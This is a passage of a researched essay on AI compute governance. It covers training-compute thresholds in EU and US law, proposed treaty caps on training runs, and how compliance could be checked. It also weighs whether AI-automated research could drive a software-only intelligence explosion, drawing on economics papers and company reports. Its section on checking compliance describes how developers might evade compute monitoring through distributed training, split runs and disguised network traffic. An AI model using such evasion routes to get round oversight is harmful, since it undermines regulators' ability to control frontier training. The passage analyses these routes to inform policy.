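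The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that sought to limit enforcement of state AI laws and told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*.

### How many models cross each line

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so even counts of existing models above a threshold are estimates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research institute GovAI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

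These forecasts were made before 2026, and slower growth in spending would lower the numbers. But if the forecasts are roughly right, a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will cover hundreds, and the AI Office would have more systemic-risk models to oversee than safety staff.

### Objections to a fixed figure

Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less effective. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, by the end of 2026 a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from that time with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have cost about $260,000 at 2024 rental prices. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the developer would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still far below the threshold. Meanwhile, a typical new model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP is far behind the best ones.

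Grok 3 exceeds both the EU and American training-compute thresholds. Kimi K2 Thinking, released nine months later, exceeds neither, yet it scored higher on Epoch AI's capability index. The Commission could still designate Kimi K2 Thinking as a model with systemic risk, but it would have to identify the model and justify the designation.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall in response depends on the risk it targets. A threshold meant to catch a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch unstudied abilities in the newest models should rise with the largest training runs. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the second purpose, so raising its threshold is the more natural update. Heim and Koessler accept reasons for moving a threshold in either direction and add that society may learn to cope with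 an ability that was once dangerous.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that a model below a training-compute threshold might match those above it if its user uses enough compute on each answer. The AI Act's threshold excludes this inference compute, as the 2023 order's did. Ord thinks the effect is limited, because a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Counting inference toward the threshold would not work well, since the same model would then fall above or below it depending on how each customer used it. He suggests that lawmakers might keep a threshold at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and add a lower one. The lower threshold would cover many more models, so it would probably need to be combined with another test.

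Developers can also combine techniques to build a highly capable model without exceeding the training-compute threshold. *Beyond Training* lists several, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an already trained model.

Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", rejects fixed compute thresholds altogether. She argued in 2024 that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler agree with much of her criticism of compute as a proxy for risk, but reply that she overlooks the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them.

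Their reply is good as long as crossing the threshold only triggers notification and testing. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold loses some staff time, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. But the reply depends on regulators checking models below the threshold, which takes staff they don't have. It also doesn't justify a law that bans models outright based on compute.

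### Proposals to cap training

Some proposals would do that. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements on AI, four of which give compute figures. The last column of the table below shows how many H100s, running at a third of their peak speed, would reach each ban's threshold in 90 days.

| Lead author of the plan | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s needed to reach the ban |
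|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 390 |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 | Not given | 3,900 |
| Miotti | 10^27 | 10^25 | 390,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 390,000 |

The thousandfold spread reflects different goals. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would stop only runs larger than any publicly known, while one at 10^24 would have forbidden almost every leading model of the past few years. Miotti's plan also limits speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre's to 10^20, which gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run. At full speed, a computer at the lower limit would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at the higher limit about four months.

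The strictest plan is a full treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025, so the draft also forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that predate the treaty. Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s at full speed would reach in about a week. The draft sets monitoring at this level because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and hobbyists would not reach it by accident.

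If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, training with 10^24 FLOP would in about two years achieve what takes 10^25 FLOP now. The draft treaty addresses this by restricting research on algorithms and letting its technical body change the thresholds. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, the cap would also slow some of the progress that makes it less effective, and the technical body would have to lower it less often.

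### Checking compliance

The level of a cap largely determines how hard compliance is to check. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs a data centre whose size and power supply are difficult to hide, but 390 H100s would fit in an ordinary server room. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that a cap works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the cap remain harmless. Cheaper chips and better algorithms make both conditions harder to meet.

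Distributed training, in which many separate clusters work on one model over ordinary networks, also makes compute thresholds harder to enforce. Under the treaty draft, monitoring starts at 16 H100s. A cluster of 15 running at a third of its peak speed would take more than six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred such clusters could do it in under four weeks if they lost no time exchanging data. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies, though it acknowledges that competent adversaries might disguise the traffic.

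Another idea is to make large clusters impossible to build by limiting how fast chips can exchange data, either in the chip itself or through slow cables in the data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers such limits but argues that they would probably not be enough by themselves, because a developer could split a large run into smaller pieces that each obey the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which have deliberately slowed links, and this is another reason to doubt that such limits would be enough.

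Existing laws rely mostly on what developers report. In a November 2026 open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Inspectors could compare a developer's reported total with the number of chips it owns or rents and the hours they ran. That would reveal a large understatement, but inspectors would also need to see what the chips were doing to tell whether they were training a new model or serving customers.

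### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that he wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let rival companies coordinate on safety. She adds that the EU had already written much of this into law by August 2025. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The Trump administration opposes international regulation.

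Companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to check on one another, and compute is one of the few things they might be able to check. But capping training runs at the size of today's largest would not stop progress, because algorithms would keep improving and developers could spend more on inference. The cap would slow progress more if better algorithms depend on ever larger runs, but nobody has tested whether they do at the scale of today's models.

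## Automated AI research: whether more researchers can replace more chips

A cap on training runs would still let researchers look for better algorithms, and AI systems now do a growing part of that work. If AI systems come to do nearly all of it, a company could add researchers by running more copies of a model. But testing a new idea usually takes an experiment, which needs chips. Moravec's question in its current form is whether compute for experiments would determine how fast AI progresses once research labour became almost unlimited.

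People who expect a "software-only intelligence explosion" think AI progress could accelerate without any new chips. AI systems would improve the algorithms, the better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers would improve the algorithms again. Sceptics think the extra researchers would soon be waiting for computing time.

### A formula for research output

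Hanson told Moravec in 1998 that their argument about people and computers needed a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one from economics:

research output = (a × compute^r + (1 − a) × labour^r)^(1/r).

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent r, which is below 1, sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use about 2% more compute per researcher. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At r = 0, where σ is 1, the formula becomes compute^a × labour^(1 − a).

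The table gives compute and labour equal weights, keeps compute fixed and increases only the labour.

| Labour | Output if r = 0.5 (σ = 2) | Output if r = 0 (σ = 1) | Output if r = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.46 times | 1.41 times | 1.38 times |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 270 | 32 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.7 |

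In the last column, where labour has grown 100-fold, doubling it again raises output by only 9%, while doubling compute raises it by 80%. Compute is then clearly the limiting input.

Even this ceiling allows a large acceleration. If algorithmic efficiency now triples each year, research that was 3.9 times as fast would raise it about 70-fold a year, provided the extra effort turned fully into speed and ideas got no harder to find.

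Both conditions are doubtful, so Whitfill and Wu account for them in the formula. They assume that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × (research output)^λ, where A is the current quality of the algorithms. If φ is below 1, the same effort gives a smaller percentage gain as algorithms get better. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in one another's way.

The case for a software-only explosion depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating when φ + λ is more than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, so φ alone would have to exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating. They find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then already set off an explosion.

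### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies came to use far more compute per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, implying that labour can easily replace compute.

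They then measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

The estimates disagree because a unit of compute became cheaper while a full-sized experiment became more expensive. If the price of a FLOP falls to a fifth and the largest training run grows 50-fold, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. A company that then spends more of its budget on compute may be switching to the cheaper input or paying more for experiments it can't do without.

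The first estimate uses better data, but accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed it if it described research correctly. The estimate also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They call the results of this check qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would put a ceiling on output.

The second estimate has a worse problem. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. They also assumed that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025, so both estimates describe how companies traded human researchers against chips and can't show how companies would trade AI researchers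 against them.

### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for two Chinese companies that had since disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public.

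| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough estimates because Denain and Wu had to assume rental prices and how efficiently the chips ran. They are also shares of spending, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar because chips sit idle between runs and after failures. But a company that spends most of its research compute budget on work other than final runs must think that work is valuable.

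These figures also show that the assumption of one third is uncertain. If research compute means everything except the final runs, OpenAI's research compute was about nine times its training compute. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would.

Spending can also suggest how much labour matters, because a company that divides its budget well should spend on each input in proportion to how much a 1% increase in it would add to output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If so, the equal weights in the table of research output give labour too much weight. With a weight of a third, 100 times the labour gives 4.6 times the output at r =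 0, instead of 10 times, and the ceiling at r = −0.4 falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 also suggests that chips were scarce. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra, a powerful new model, for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but researchers moved other models onto the chips, which offset about 85% of the decline. They evidently had other experiments waiting. The figures cover only one week, however, and do not show whether the substitute experiments were as useful.

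### Small experiments and full-sized ones

Researchers can make up for a lack of chips by learning more from each operation. They can choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before a run starts and test ideas on small models. If a result from a model trained with a thousandth of the compute reliably holds at full size, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu treat the gain from small-scale tests as fixed. If AI systems became much better than people at predicting large runs from small ones, extra labour could replace chips even if researchers need results for full-sized models.

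The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest small experiments would be enough for some discoveries. Most of the post-2017 changes to the Transformer that they tested helped about equally at different model sizes, so a small experiment would have measured them correctly. But it would have underrated the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment in which a team of AI agents studied how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, their result didn't carry over cleanly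 to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Better algorithms could also free compute. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for ten full-sized experiments a year, and an improvement halves the compute needed to match its current best model. It can now run twenty experiments at that level of ability. But if it uses the improvement to train better models with as much compute as before, it can still run only ten. So the efficiency gain relieves the shortage only if researchers can learn what they need from models below the frontier.

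Cunningham and his colleagues give another reason to doubt that progress must stop without more chips. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected each run to be larger than the last. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work better at a fixed size, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### What the laboratories report

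The most detailed evidence about automated research comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measured their own staff and systems. Outsiders can't check most of their figures.

| Company and date | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Share of merged code written by its model Claude | Over 80% | Counts code, not research results |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity |
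| Anthropic, March 2026 | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with AI, compared with none | About 4 times | Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Time worked by agents for each day worked by a person | 3.1 working days | Counts time, not results |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Successful tasks of 4–8 hours in which a person had to step in | Over half | An AI system judged success |

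OpenAI also reports that each researcher who runs experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. Agents probably helped, but the company notes that its compute had also grown a great deal. We would therefore expect this increase whether labour or compute had been limiting the number of experiments.

Both companies describe several bottlenecks. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease, but its agents still do very little high-level planning. Anthropic says that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time but still require compute, and that people are still better at choosing problems and judging results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is a labour shortage,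 though AI may soon be able to do the reviewing.

Companies raising money for data centres have a reason to stress their need for chips. But Chinese developers have also said that a lack of compute limited their research.

AI agents also use the computing power they are supposed to replace. According to Cunningham and his colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total compute is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves less of it for their experiments.

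How much agents can discover depends on how much people have already found. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

METR set a harder test, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had already made 82 improvements that together made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human work costs about $2,500 for each further 1% speed-up, so $10,000 would have bought roughly 4%.

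*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot can clear the low branches quickly, but its speed there is a poor guide to how soon it will reach the high ones. Anthropic's test starts with a problem whose easy improvements are still available, while METR's starts with one where people have spent a long time finding them. Research at a leading company probably includes both kinds of problem.

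### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Cunningham and his colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help research before progress sped up without more people or chips. By their estimates, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 0.065 points, and 1% more research effort produces about 1% more efficiency. Research effort here combines people, AI systems doing research and compute for experiments.

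If each point on the index added about 15% to research effort, the 0.065 points would add 1%. That would raise efficiency by another 1%, and the process would sustain itself. With less than 15% per point, each gain would be smaller than the last.

The economists compare this threshold with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a gain of nearly 12-fold.

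The comparison is sensitive to its inputs. The fourfold figure is a gain in what people produce, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour's weight is a third and r = 0, four times the labour raises research effort by about 59%, or 3% per point, far below the threshold. On the other hand, the economists assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it instead rises tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the economists' 9%.

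The economists also say that the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July, two of them wrote for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This seems right, because nobody has measured the most important number, how much a more capable model adds to research as a whole.

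Other models leave out experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour, and notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent an explosion even if those conditions held.

Cunningham and his colleagues suggest that an AI company could measure σ directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They also suggest two cheaper options: using AI agents in place of the extra people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

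The survey is unlikely to settle the question. In the table of research output, doubling labour raises output by 38% if r is −0.4 and by 46% if r is 0.5, and a manager could hardly guess accurately enough to tell the two apart. The difference becomes large only when labour grows at least tenfold while compute stays the same. Companies have rarely been able to try this with people, but they could try it with agents if they counted the chips that run the agents separately from those that run the experiments.
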